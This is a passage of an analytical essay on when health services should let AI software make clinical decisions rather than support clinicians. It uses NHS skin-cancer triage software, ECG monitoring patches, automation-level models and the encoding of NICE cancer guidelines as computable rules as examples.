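# Deciding whether to automate a clinical decision: encodability, reversibility and the need for a human relationship

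## The three criteria and the choice they are meant to guide

AI systems in health care either help a clinician make a decision or make it themselves. For example, a program may mark a suspicious patch on a scan for a radiologist to look at, or it may send a patient home. Health services, regulators and developers must choose between these roles for each decision they consider giving to software, and good average accuracy does not settle the choice. In April 2026, researchers based mainly in Bern and New York proposed three criteria for deciding: whether people can state the necessary knowledge explicitly, whether anyone can undo a wrong decision, and whether the care depends on a human relationship.

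England's National Health Service (NHS) already faces the choice of whether to automate a clinical decision in its skin cancer clinics. When a general practitioner (GP) urgently refers a patient with a mole that might be cancer, someone must decide whether the patient needs to see a dermatologist soon or can leave the urgent queue. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a program from the London company Skin Analytics, can now do this. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, upload the images, and receive a suspected diagnosis from a fixed algorithm. If DERM labels the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it labels the lesion benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it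 changes. DERM is authorised for use alone or with a "second read" by a healthcare professional.

DERM has moved beyond the pilot stage. In *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that all 18 NHS trusts in the South East would start using it from autumn 2026, extending it to another 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts in England already had it. It is attractive because dermatologists are scarce and most patients urgently referred to them do not have skin cancer. In *Committee discussion*, advisers to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, noted that only 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be skin cancer. They also cited a 2021 count of 659 consultant dermatologists in England and 159 full-time vacancies.

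The committee had company data from April 2020 to November 2023 that put DERM's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, at 97%, and 95% for melanoma. One study found a sensitivity of 94.0% for DERM and 97.0% for dermatologists working from images. Another found 96.0% for DERM and 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient in person. The confidence intervals overlapped in both studies, and neither tested for equivalence.

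According to Skin Analytics' own monitoring data, which Stanciuc quotes, DERM rules out skin cancer correctly 99.5% of the time. If that means the share of benign labels that are right, the figure depends heavily on how rare cancer is among the referrals. For example, suppose 60 of 1,000 lesions are cancers. With the 97% sensitivity and a specificity (the share of harmless lesions that DERM labels harmless) of 42%, the value in the company's economic model, DERM would miss about two cancers and clear about 395 of the 940 harmless lesions. About two of the 397 or so patients it would discharge would have cancer, so 99.5% of the discharges would be correct even with two missed cancers per thousand lesions.

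A second read reduces the number of misses. NICE's external assessors estimated it could raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%. It also reduces the time DERM saves. At two trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges.

NICE's committee at first recommended more research. A resolution panel then found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, and in May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for three years while the NHS gathers the missing evidence. NICE's *Recommendations* require regular monitoring of DERM's performance. They also require a professional to review every patient with black or brown skin, because most of the data come from white patients. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. The University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM* page describes the comparative study that should fill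 the gaps, which will use the records of at least 200,000 adults from up to 16 trusts. The study was still being set up in 2026.

So some trusts let software discharge patients before anyone knows how it compares with a well-run service without it. Better accuracy figures would make this more acceptable, but the committee had several kinds of worry. Clinical experts pointed out that DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two of pre-cancer, while a dermatologist knows many more. Lay members feared missed cancers, since skin cancer can kill. Some patients wanted the reassurance of a professional's review. The three criteria correspond roughly to these worries.

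### Automation, augmentation and monitoring

*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "assigned authority" for how much of the thinking an AI system takes over, and distinguishes three modes.

In automation, the AI system makes the decision or performs the step, and people check it afterwards, if at all. DERM on its own works this way for each lesion it labels benign. In augmentation, a person weighs the system's output along with other information and makes the decision. DERM with a second read is augmentation, and so is DERM on its own when it flags a possible cancer, because a dermatologist then reviews the case.

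In monitoring, the AI system observes how a person reasons and gives feedback for quality control or learning, without changing the current decision. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) developed and validated a similar system at two institutions. Their language model assesses the clinical reasoning doctors write in health records. Such feedback may change how a doctor reasons about the next patient, but it comes too late to affect the patient described in the note.

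One product can work in two modes at once, as DERM does with benign and suspicious lesions. Safavi-Naini and colleagues therefore assign authority to each narrowly specified task rather than to a whole product. They define each task along eight dimensions, such as the condition and the care setting.

They also warn that labels can mislead. The layout of a screen, the way it presents confidence and the software's place in the working day can all change how much authority a system has in practice. A second reader who has a few seconds per image and sees the word "benign" before the picture may do little more than confirm it, even if the system is described as augmentation. The label "autonomous" can be misread too. The University of Southampton team uses it for one of its study arms and explains that it does not mean an absence of NHS oversight or of a safety process around the decision. Automation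 removes the person from the moment of decision, but people can still audit the results, stop the system or give patients a way back into care.

### Fast and slow reasoning

Safavi-Naini and colleagues base their advice on dual-process theory, the dominant account of diagnostic reasoning, which separates a fast, intuitive mode of thinking from a slow, analytical one.

System I, also called clinical intuition, is rapid pattern recognition. It draws on "illness scripts", compact mental pictures of a disease that link who tends to get it, what goes wrong in the body and how it shows. An emergency physician who glances at a heart tracing, recognises a heart attack and calls the catheter team is using System I. Clinicians can't consciously put much of this process into words. System II, or analytical reasoning, is deliberate. Clinicians form hypotheses, look for findings that would distinguish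 between them and work towards a conclusion in steps they can describe. They turn to it when a case is atypical, the stakes are high or intuition leaves them uneasy.

Experts move back and forth between the two. The paper adds a checking process, reflection, in which the clinician asks whether the evidence is good enough and what would happen if they were wrong. An experienced clinician who feels sure may skip it, which saves time but occasionally lets an error through.

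Research gives little support for treating System I as the weak part and System II as the remedy. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) describes the two systems as strategies and habits of thought, without implying that they are separate parts of the brain, and notes that fast judgments from little information are sometimes highly accurate. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at removing bias has had inconsistent benefits. Software that only slows a doctor down may therefore do little to improve accuracy.

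Safavi-Naini and colleagues turn the model into a design rule. They hold that System I tasks suit automation if developers can feasibly collect the training data. System II tasks, which require deliberation over novel presentations, trade-offs between values or a patient's preferences, call for augmentation, because they involve moral judgment and accountability that must stay with people. DERM looks like a fair candidate for automation under this rule, since recognising a harmless mole is largely pattern recognition. But Safavi-Naini and colleagues also say that tasks resting on tacit clinical intuition may never suit automation, however well the software performs, which is hard to reconcile with the rule.

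The argument about System II also conflates slow thinking with moral judgment. A pharmacist who works through a dosing table reasons slowly and explicitly but need not face any conflict of values. By the argument's own logic, a decision stays with a person because it involves moral judgment, and slow thinking is at best a rough sign of that.

They also apply the model to software, comparing an image classifier's single pass to System I and a language model's step-by-step work on a problem to System II. Greengrass, in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, doubts that giving AI a human-style two-system structure has any functional advantage beyond possibly saving computation, since AI systems do not need mental shortcuts to be fast. This objection weakens the inference that software should do a task because people do it quickly, but it does not undermine the model as a description of clinicians.

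### What the criteria claim

The three criteria follow the design rule and are meant to guide the choice between automation and augmentation for each task. The first is encodability. Knowledge that can be stated explicitly, as in guidelines, protocols and diagnostic criteria, supports automation, while tacit expertise, which skilled people use without stating it, favours augmentation. The second is reversibility. Irreversible or high-stakes decisions warrant greater human oversight, in line with certification schemes that grant autonomy in phases. The third is relational requirements. Tasks whose therapeutic goals depend on human connection call for augmentation "even when technically automatable".

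Although they stand side by side, these are claims of different kinds, and different evidence bears on each.

Encodability concerns whether automation is feasible. If a guideline states which dose goes with which blood result, a programmer can put it into software and an auditor can check the output against it. Both have little to work from when experts cannot say what worries them about a patient. Machine learning complicates this, because a classifier can learn from labelled examples without anyone writing down the rules. Even if software can do a task, a hospital still needs a reason to automate it, such as the shortage of dermatologists.

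Reversibility concerns risk, which for DERM depends on the direction of the error. When DERM flags a harmless mole, a dermatologist sees the case next and can correct the label, though the patient goes through an appointment and perhaps a biopsy. When DERM is used autonomously and labels a melanoma benign, the case may not be reviewed again unless the patient notices a change and comes back. Whether the error can be reversed then depends heavily on the advice in the discharge letter.

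The wording of this criterion covers two properties that don't always go together. Stakes are how bad the outcome of a wrong decision is. Reversibility is how far people can notice and undo the decision before it does lasting harm. An overdose is a high-stakes error but a reversible one if a nurse catches it in time for the antidote, while a small biopsy scar is permanent but matters little. The "greater" oversight the criterion requires is also a matter of degree. A trust could meet it with a second read of every benign label or a regular audit of discharged patients, but only the second read would turn automation into augmentation.

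Relational requirements concern the purpose of care, so making a model more accurate does not satisfy them. If a treatment works partly through another person's attention, software that produces the same words may still fail to achieve the treatment's aim. A patient's preference for a person does not by itself establish such a requirement. Evaluators interviewed 21 patients who had been offered DERM, and NICE's committee heard that they were highly satisfied, mostly with the speed, though a professional's review mattered to some of them. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports on a larger study of AI in general practice, in which more than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public chose between imaginary AI tools. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and people preferred tools used by a clinician to ones they would use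 alone at home.

Findings like these show that many people want a human involved, but not that telling someone a mole is harmless works only when a human does it. The preference can still affect outcomes. NICE's lay members suspected that patients who distrust an all-clear from software would go back to their GP.

The criteria also differ in strength. Explicit knowledge "supports" automation and high stakes "warrant" more oversight, but both words leave room for other considerations. Only the relational criterion limits software to augmentation regardless of what it can do.

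### How much support they have

The paper is long and theoretical, and it states the criteria in one short paragraph. It cites a 2006 philosophical article by S. G. Henry on tacit knowledge in medicine for encodability, but gives no citation for reversibility or relational requirements. Considerable research supports the account of System I and System II, but that research concerns how clinicians reason, not whether hospitals that sort decisions by these criteria harm fewer patients than hospitals that sort them another way. The paper reports no trial of the criteria on actual decisions.

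The criteria also have no thresholds. Safavi-Naini and colleagues say that automation requires higher performance than augmentation, but they leave the level for each task to a consensus based on clinical expertise, patients' perspectives, regulatory requirements and the institution's risk tolerance. They give no scale for how explicit the knowledge must be or how much a task depends on human connection, and they don't say how to weigh the criteria when they conflict.

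The authors write that the framework still needs validation through prospective use on specific clinical AI systems. To test the criteria, separate teams would presumably rate the same decisions independently to see whether they agree, and researchers would then follow the patients to see whether the ratings predicted where automation went wrong.

Until someone does this, two trusts could apply the paragraph to DERM in good faith and reach different decisions, and the wording of the criteria would not show that either was mistaken. One trust might count a missed melanoma as irreversible and keep the second read for every patient. The other might decide that a missed melanoma is reversible enough, because patients get a discharge letter and can go back to their GP, and let DERM discharge patients on its own.

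## Dividing care into separate decisions

The two trusts at least asked about the same decision, DERM's discharge of a patient. A trust could not give one answer to whether "DERM" as a whole is reversible, because flagging a lesion and clearing one are separate decisions that can go wrong in different ways. It makes even less sense to assess a whole specialty at once, since dermatology includes both reading a photograph and telling someone that they have melanoma.

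Safavi-Naini and colleagues go further, arguing that testing a system on one task gives minimal evidence about its performance on another. They cite an analysis of radiology software in which fewer than 6% of models kept their original performance on outside data. The area under the curve, a measure of how well a model separates sick from healthy patients, fell by 8% on average. These figures are a good reason to retest software in each new place. But "minimal" seems too strong, because an average fall of 8% means much of the performance carried over, at least for the same task in a different hospital.

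### Where one decision ends and another begins

Most care is a series of small steps, and someone has to choose how to group them into decisions. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, by Wilson, Natali and colleagues, takes a rule for this from decision analysis. Successive steps count as one decision unless the information or other influences change from one step to the next, or the people at each step value the outcomes differently.

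Triage and the step after it often seem to address the same question, but triage uses limited data on many patients so that the later step can use fuller data on a few. Designers may therefore want triage to be more sensitive or more specific than the later step, and they can't choose well if they treat the two as one decision.

Under this rule, DERM and a dermatologist who then reviews the same photographs are making one decision, provided both weigh a missed cancer against a wasted appointment in the same way. A dermatologist who examines the patient in clinic has new information and so makes a separate decision. The clinic's accuracy does not justify letting DERM discharge patients, because the patients DERM discharges are not seen there.

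Wilson and colleagues also mention cases where the result of one step is the only influence on the next. If a trust sends a discharge letter whenever DERM labels a lesion "benign", the label alone determines whether the patient is discharged. The trust should therefore apply the criteria to the discharge, even if it lists "classify the lesion" and "discharge the patient" separately and says that the software does only the classifying.

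### Describing the decision

Before applying the criteria, a trust needs to answer five questions. For DERM used alone, the answers might be:

1. What is the decision? Whether this patient can leave the urgent skin cancer pathway.
2. What are the inputs? Smartphone and dermoscopic photographs of the lesion.
3. Who acts on the output? The service that sends the discharge letter.
4. At which step of reasoning does the AI enter? At the recognition of the lesion and, if the letter follows automatically, at the action too.
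5. What authority does it have there? Automation for benign labels.

Safavi-Naini and colleagues' eight dimensions cover most of this. Five describe the clinical situation: the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the professional's role and the task. The other three describe the AI's part: its authority, where it enters the reasoning, and whom or what it serves. It may serve a professional, a patient, the conversation between them, or the "ecosystem", such as a records system or an ambulance service.

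The paper lists 1,918 conditions, 7 phases, 12 settings, 58 tasks and 86 roles, which multiply to about 804 million clinical situations. The three AI dimensions allow 84 combinations (3 × 7 × 4), which brings the total to roughly 67 billion. Many of these make no clinical sense, as the paper acknowledges, and no health service could test more than a tiny fraction of the rest. The dimensions are more useful as a checklist for a single decision.

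However, none of the checklist's eight dimensions covers skin colour or the camera that took the picture, even though NICE's extra review for patients with black or brown skin splits DERM's discharge decision by patient group. The answer to the second question should therefore include which patients the data come from and how staff collected the data.

The paper lists seven points at which an AI system can contribute to a person's reasoning. For a patient who arrives breathless, software could collect the oxygen readings (input), turn them into a trend (data processor) or list possible causes (hypothesis). It could recognise the pattern of heart failure at once (System I) or compare the possible causes step by step (System II). It could also warn that the evidence is weak (reflection) or order a drug (action).

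The entry point affects how an error spreads. A wrong oxygen reading distorts everything that follows. Errors in the middle steps directly affect the conclusion, so the authors ask for higher accuracy there and for output that clinicians can interpret. An error at the action step leaves the earlier reasoning intact but can still harm the patient, for example by delivering the wrong drug.

System I, or intuitive thinking, is a special case because automating it adds to the clinician's mental work. A clinician's own intuition works below awareness, but the clinician has to read a program's answer and decide what to make of it, however quickly it appears.

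### A patch for atrial fibrillation

The main worked example is a patient with paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that comes and goes and can lead to a stroke. The patient wears a patch that continuously records an electrocardiogram (ECG). Several AI agents, programs that each handle part of the work, process the recording. No entry point is stated for the questions to the patient, but input fits best.

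| Step | Entry point | Who or what receives the output | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the heart signal | Input | The next program | Automation |
| Extract features of an abnormal rhythm | Data processor | The classifying program | Automation |
| Sort the abnormality by urgency | Hypothesis | The clinician | Augmentation |
| Send the clinician a summary | Action | The clinician | Automation for routine alerts, augmentation for consequential ones |
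| Ask the patient about symptoms and medication | Input | The patient, whose answers add to the history | Augmentation |
| Dispatch an ambulance | Action | The ambulance service | A clinician confirms first |

The authority drops at the urgency step. The reason given is that the result informs the clinician's reasoning rather than bypassing it. This is close to circular, since the result informs the clinician only because the designers chose to show it to one. A study of a real system provides a better reason.

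In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) tested a model called DeepRhythmAI on recordings from 14,606 patients, who wore a monitor for 14 days on average. ECG technicians annotated the same recordings, and panels of cardiologists judged a random sample of 5,235 events. The model missed a critical rhythm disturbance in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. It also raised more false alarms, with 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with 5 for the technicians.

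The share of false alarms differed greatly between heart rhythms, even with the same patch and model. The model's reports of atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds were correct 82% of the time. Its reports of ventricular tachycardia (a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm) lasting at least 10 seconds were correct only 27% of the time. If a service sent an ambulance for every such report of ventricular tachycardia, nearly three in four would go to patients who did not have it. A physician should therefore confirm these reports before anyone acts on them, while a routine note about atrial fibrillation might need less checking.

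The study also shows that the first two rows of the table can include an important clinical decision. Physicians would confirm only the episodes that the model selects, so no professional would look at most of the recording. "Extract features of an abnormal rhythm" therefore includes deciding that the rest of the fortnight contains nothing dangerous, which is the decision that matters for a patient with an undetected heart block. The low rate of missed cases that Johnson and colleagues report is a good argument for automating this decision, and a much better one than its position at an early entry point.

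Other services involve people at different steps. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a randomised trial of screening people without symptoms. An algorithm finds candidate episodes, technicians at the patch company iRhythm classify them, and the study team receives a report, which it does not check against the trace. The algorithm alone still decides which parts of the recording to leave out.

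The last row of the table is harder to accept as it stands. Safavi-Naini and colleagues call the ambulance an irreversible intervention and require confirmation first, but a dispatcher can recall it, and a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait for a clinician to open a message. *Wearable saving lives* (Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues, 2026) describes a 69-year-old man whose heart stopped while he was running alone. His watch detected the fall, alerted his family and called the emergency number without anyone's confirmation. Relatives began resuscitation about six or seven minutes after he collapsed, the ambulance crew arrived about a minute and a half later, and he recovered fully.

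One case can't show how often watches call for no reason, and this watch detected a fall, not a heart rhythm. But the case suggests that dispatching an ambulance involves more than one decision. If a patient with an odd trace is answering questions, a clinician has time to look at it. If the patient has collapsed or stopped answering, the system has new information. By Wilson and colleagues' rule, this is a new decision, and a different authority may be appropriate.

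### When systems are chained

A hospital can approve every row of such a table and still end up with a system it would not have approved as a whole, because the combined system can have more authority than anyone certified for any of its parts. Safavi-Naini and colleagues describe a clinician who works with an augmenting program at the input step and thinks she is still doing the reasoning, unaware that another program later makes the diagnosis on its own.

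Authority grows in this way because later steps build on the results of earlier ones. A physician who reviews every alert can reject a false one but can't catch an episode that the software never passed on. A misread laboratory value can affect the list of possible diagnoses and then the recommendation, by which point it looks like an established fact. People also adjust their decisions to what they expect to happen at the next step. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a doctor who marks a bypass operation as an emergency because the budget for non-emergency referrals has run out. An AI system that later treats "emergency" as a clinical finding will give that patient a priority that the illness does not justify.

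Safavi-Naini and colleagues propose that a chain should not present its output with more authority than its most restrictive step allows, unless explicit governance covers the whole chain's behaviour. In the patch, the urgency step is limited to augmentation, so the chain should offer its results as advice to a clinician. Even the automatic routine alerts would need their own governance.

The limit is a sensible default, but it fits poorly with the rest of the paper. The authors recommend monitoring authority for agents at the input step, because later steps can correct their errors, whereas the patch automates that step. If the recording agent had only monitoring authority, the limit would hold the whole chain to monitoring, and the patch could not affect the patient's current care. Fetching a laboratory value for today's decision also falls outside the authors' definition of monitoring,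 so the patch example is probably the better guide.

A chain can also respect the limit and still be dangerous. Suppose a program discards most of a recording and a physician confirms the rest. The output reaches the physician as advice, as the limit requires, but nobody looks at what the program discarded. The limit restricts the authority of the final output, but not what earlier steps have already decided. A hospital would also have to ask which cases drop out at each step and whether anyone sees them.

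The paper does not specify what explicit governance should contain, but it suggests that an agent pause when it reaches the limit of its competence and request confirmation from a person or from another agent with proven competence in the next task. Confirmation from another agent adds a check but no human judgment, so an approval form should state which kind of confirmation it refers to.

### An older model of the same choice

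Engineers had to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far, long before clinical AI. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Designers choose a level of automation for each stage separately.

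The levels come from a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At the bottom, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At the next level, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. Above that, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and at the top it acts and ignores the person. This scale is finer than the choice between augmentation and automation. A patch that called an ambulance unless a clinician cancelled within 30 seconds would sit at the veto level. The three-mode scheme would count it as automation because the call goes out if nobody does anything, but the clinician has far more control than with a system that makes the call and reports it the next day.

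Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objected that a single scale from human control to automation implies that more automation always means less control. He proposed measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. An ECG service could do this by automating the reading while letting physicians open the full recording and change the alarm thresholds.

Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design first by its effects on its users' mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the severity of a bad outcome were secondary criteria. Severity is an early form of the "high-stakes" half of the reversibility criterion, but it leaves out whether anyone can undo the error. Reliability is closest to encodability, but software can reliably do a task that nobody can put into rules. Nothing in the model corresponds to the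 need for a human relationship.

The three criteria leave out the loss of skill, which came first in the older model. A hospital could automate ECG reading, satisfy all three criteria, and find ten years later that it has no technicians able to check the software. Safavi-Naini and colleagues discuss this loss as something to evaluate in a system, not as a reason for or against automating a decision.

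The four stages help show which parts of a task a broad claim about AI covers. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) applied them to checking a patient's medicines when care is transferred. Staff compile the best possible list of what the patient takes, find discrepancies with what doctors have ordered, and resolve them. The review found 94 studies up to June 2024. All of them dealt with compiling the list, two also looked for discrepancies, and none tried to resolve one. Only one study tested usability, and the rest developed models on past data. In these studies, "AI for medication reconciliation" almost always meant software that extracts drug names and doses from notes and photographs. People still made the decisions that could harm a patient, such as whether to stop a blood thinner.

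*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) similarly recommends that designers of clinical AI choose the form of automation independently for each activity. This is a good way to start, but the choices affect one another once the activities form a chain, so someone has to review them together at the end.

### When the label does not match the work

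When care is divided poorly, the label for a step often does not describe what people do. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an analysis of the European Union's data protection rules on automated decisions, explains that in decision support for skin images, the professional should look at both the original picture and the software's classification before making the diagnosis. If staff see only the classification, or if the discharge letter goes out before anyone opens the picture, the software is making the decision, even if the contract calls it decision support.

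Records of disagreement can help tell the two apart. The second readers who overturned so many of DERM's proposed discharges were plainly reconsidering them. A disagreement rate near zero is harder to interpret, because the software may be excellent or the readers may have stopped checking it out of automation bias.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends replacing the single label with a report on four points: what a robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without continuous human input; and who approves, overrides and answers for it. Such a report would make a mislabelled system easier to spot, but it would not reveal that clinicians had begun using the system for something else.

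The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw signs of this with stroke software. Its 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, concerns programs that flag brain scans with a suspected blockage of a large artery so that a specialist can read them sooner. The programs leave every scan in the reading queue, can't rule out a blockage, and may not cover all the vessels in the brain. Reports from practice suggested that some providers did not know this, and the FDA warned that relying on the software for diagnosis could lead to injury or death. The FDA did not say in the letter how often this happened.

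The software is meant to decide which scan a specialist reads next. If it fails to flag a blockage, the specialist still reads the scan in its normal turn. But a doctor who takes the absence of an alert to mean that there is no blockage is using the software to make a diagnosis, and the patient may miss the short period in which treatment works. A hospital that finds its staff doing this has to evaluate the software as a diagnostic system or stop them from using it as one.

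## Testing whether the knowledge can be written as rules

Once a team knows exactly which decision it wants to automate, it can test the decision for encodability. A programmer who tries to code a published guideline soon finds gaps that a clinician would fill without noticing, even though the guideline may look explicit. Specialists in medical computing have worked on this problem for decades, and one of their checklists is a good test.

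### When to act and what to do

*The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)* (Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) offers a way to find the features of a guideline that will make it hard to put into practice. The appraisal has 31 items in 10 dimensions. Reviewers answer seven items once for the whole guideline and 20 for each recommendation, because one guideline can contain both clear and vague advice. The other four are optional and concern computability, such as whether the data that would trigger a recommendation are available.

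Reviewers record every "no" on a summary sheet as a barrier, with a suggested remedy if they have one. Shiffman and colleagues tried a simple total score but dropped it because some items matter much more than others. They treat two dimensions as critical: decidability (whether it is clear exactly when to act) and executability (whether it is clear exactly what to do). If a recommendation fails on either, different people will carry it out differently.

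The reviewers tried the appraisal on a draft guideline for children with fluid behind the eardrum. Under the draft, clinicians were to record certain findings at the "initial assessment". The reviewers pointed out that clinicians might disagree about which visit in a long course of care was the initial one, and that the draft later called for the same findings at every visit. The published guideline calls for them at each assessment. Its writers also clarified "when necessary" and "individualized management". Doctors can work around such phrases, but someone must replace them with checkable conditions before a program can apply the guideline.

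The evidence for the appraisal is thin. At a meeting in 2002, two groups of guideline experts ranked three recommendations by how easy they would be to implement. Both groups ranked aspirin after a heart attack as the easiest and investigating unexplained fainting as the hardest. The appraisal gave results consistent with this ranking, but Shiffman and colleagues carried it out themselves, after the experts had given their answers. They had not yet established whether independent reviewers would agree with one another or whether the appraisal's results predicted success in practice. The appraisal is therefore safer to use as a list of good questions than as a measurement.

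It also tests whether a recommendation is clear, not whether it is right. NICE's *Update information* for its cancer referral guideline records that in January 2026 NICE removed an incorrect recommendation on blood tests for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. A wrong recommendation can be decidable and executable, and software would apply it to every patient until someone changed the code.

### A CT scan for suspected pancreatic cancer

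That guideline, NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), last updated in April 2026, contains a recommendation that looks easy to code. It concerns people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms or conditions. For them, GPs should consider an urgent CT scan to look for pancreatic cancer, or an ultrasound scan if CT is not available. Without the ultrasound option, the rule is:

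```
IF    age is 60 or more
AND   the patient has lost weight
AND   the patient has at least one of:
        back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting,
        diarrhoea, constipation, new-onset diabetes
THEN  consider an urgent CT scan
```

The logic is simple, but only the age condition can be coded as written. The recommendation doesn't specify how much weight loss counts or over what period to measure it. A programmer might borrow a threshold from another recommendation in the same guideline. Since April 2026, that recommendation has covered people aged 60 and over with unexplained weight loss of more than 5% within six months.

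Suppose a woman of 67 has gone from 70 kg to 67 kg in four months, a loss of 4.3%, and has new back pain. Software using the borrowed 5% threshold would not suggest a scan, but software that counted any weight loss would. NICE adopted the 5% figure because, in a single study, at least 3% of patients with that much unexplained weight loss turned out to have cancer. The committee rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The figure also applies to weight loss alone, as a sign of several cancers. A smaller loss might be just as worrying in someone who also has back pain, so the borrowed threshold could exclude patients whom the CT recommendation was meant to include. Choosing the threshold is a clinical decision that a programmer should not make alone.

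The other conditions leave smaller gaps. Back pain that started 20 years ago presumably should not count, but the wording does not exclude it. It also does not specify how recent "new-onset" diabetes has to be.

The action is clearer in some respects. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2026), the consultation draft for the April update, defines "urgent" as within two weeks and "direct access" as a test for which primary care keeps clinical responsibility, including for acting on the result. So a GP knows which scan to request, how soon it should happen and who deals with the result.

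The word "consider" is difficult to write as a rule. NICE uses it for weaker recommendations than "offer" or "refer". For the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, NICE's committee found the evidence on thresholds very uncertain and noted that some patients might reasonably decline a referral that could lead to invasive tests without benefit. It therefore recommended only that GPs consider referral, taking into account the patient's preferences and other illnesses.

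Software that orders a CT scan for everyone who meets the conditions therefore does something NICE did not recommend. Software that reminds the GP to consider a scan follows the recommendation, but the GP still makes the decision, so this is augmentation. A service that automates the order has to write the missing rule itself, such as ordering the scan unless the patient declines or has had one in the past three months. NICE would not have endorsed that rule, so the service would have to justify it separately.

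Other recommendations in the guideline are easier to write as rules. One is that GPs should use the suspected cancer pathway to refer people aged 40 and over who have jaundice, which leaves little doubt about when to act or what to do. The new recommendation on unexplained weight loss is more decidable than before because its condition now has numbers, but it is still not fully executable. After assessing the patient, the GP can offer urgent investigation, referral for a suspected cancer or referral to a pathway for non-specific symptoms, and the committee left that choice to clinical judgement.

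### From narrative text to a running rule

Developers usually describe the path from a guideline to software in four levels. Chehab, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Development of computable guidelines*, use them in a checklist for guideline writers, and *Data in Diabetic Foot Care* lists who normally does the work at each. The CT recommendation might look like this:

| Level | Usual author | The CT recommendation |
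|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrative | Guideline developer | The sentence that NICE published |
| 2. Semi-structured | Clinical expert | Separate conditions and actions, with an agreed amount and period for weight loss |
| 3. Structured | Knowledge engineer | The same logic with standard codes for each symptom and test |
| 4. Executable | Local implementer | A program that reads one practice's records and prompts its GPs |

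Most of the gaps in the CT recommendation have to be filled between the first and second levels, where the work is still clinical. If nobody fills them there, a knowledge engineer will fill them later, perhaps without realising that the choice affects who gets a scan. Chehab and colleagues want specialists in health data to join the guideline group from the start, so they can raise such questions while the writers can still change the text. They also advise mapping each version of the text to its matching code. NICE changed its cancer referral guideline four times between April 2025 and April 2026, so a coded copy could go out of date within months.

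Hospitals can share the first three levels widely, but not the fourth. According to *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiovascular Risk-Reduction Clinical Practice Guidelines*, executable rules often include local data codes, details of local services and quirks in how staff use the system. A rule that works in one hospital may have no data to work with in another.

Computerized medical rules have long been hard to move between hospitals. In Arden Syntax, an early language for writing them, the author writes the logic in a standard form and puts the instructions for fetching patient data between curly braces. For example, the logic might be "if the latest potassium is below 3.0, warn the doctor", and the braces would contain the instructions for finding potassium results in that hospital's system. Another hospital can copy the logic but has to rewrite the instructions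 in the braces. This became known as the "curly braces problem".

One remedy is to agree on a common format for the data. Anani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care*, tried this with openEHR, a set of shared definitions for items in health records. They worked mainly on the contraindications to thrombolysis (reasons not to give it), a drug treatment for stroke that dissolves clots but can cause bleeding. Some were already precise, such as a stroke severity score above 25, but others were vague, such as "unclear stroke symptoms", and the team interviewed a stroke physician at length to settle what these meant. They encoded 14 of the 19 contraindications, using 80 rules for these and other parts of stroke care.

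The program's results matched a manual check in all 49 test cases. But the patients were fictitious, and the researchers had generated their data in the format the rules required. The experiment showed that the logic worked, but it didn't test the curly braces problem, which is the difficulty of connecting rules to data stored in a different format. In *Applying openEHR's Guideline Definition Language to the SITS international stroke treatment registry*, a later study with real registry data, the researchers had to map the data to the standard definitions by hand. They expect to need manual mapping whenever an older system stores its data in another form.

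### Converting guidelines with a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow, so researchers have begun using language models to write them. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert NICE's recommendations on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer into executable form.

The conversion has three steps. The model first lists the medical terms in the text, such as "weight loss" and "CT". It then defines the relations between them, such as a patient having a symptom or a doctor offering a test. Finally, it uses these terms and relations to write rules in a logic language called answer set programming. People can inspect and correct the result of each step. To apply the rules, the model turns a description of a patient into a list of facts, and a conventional reasoning program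 derives the recommendations. Anyone can trace a recommendation back to the rule and facts that produced it.

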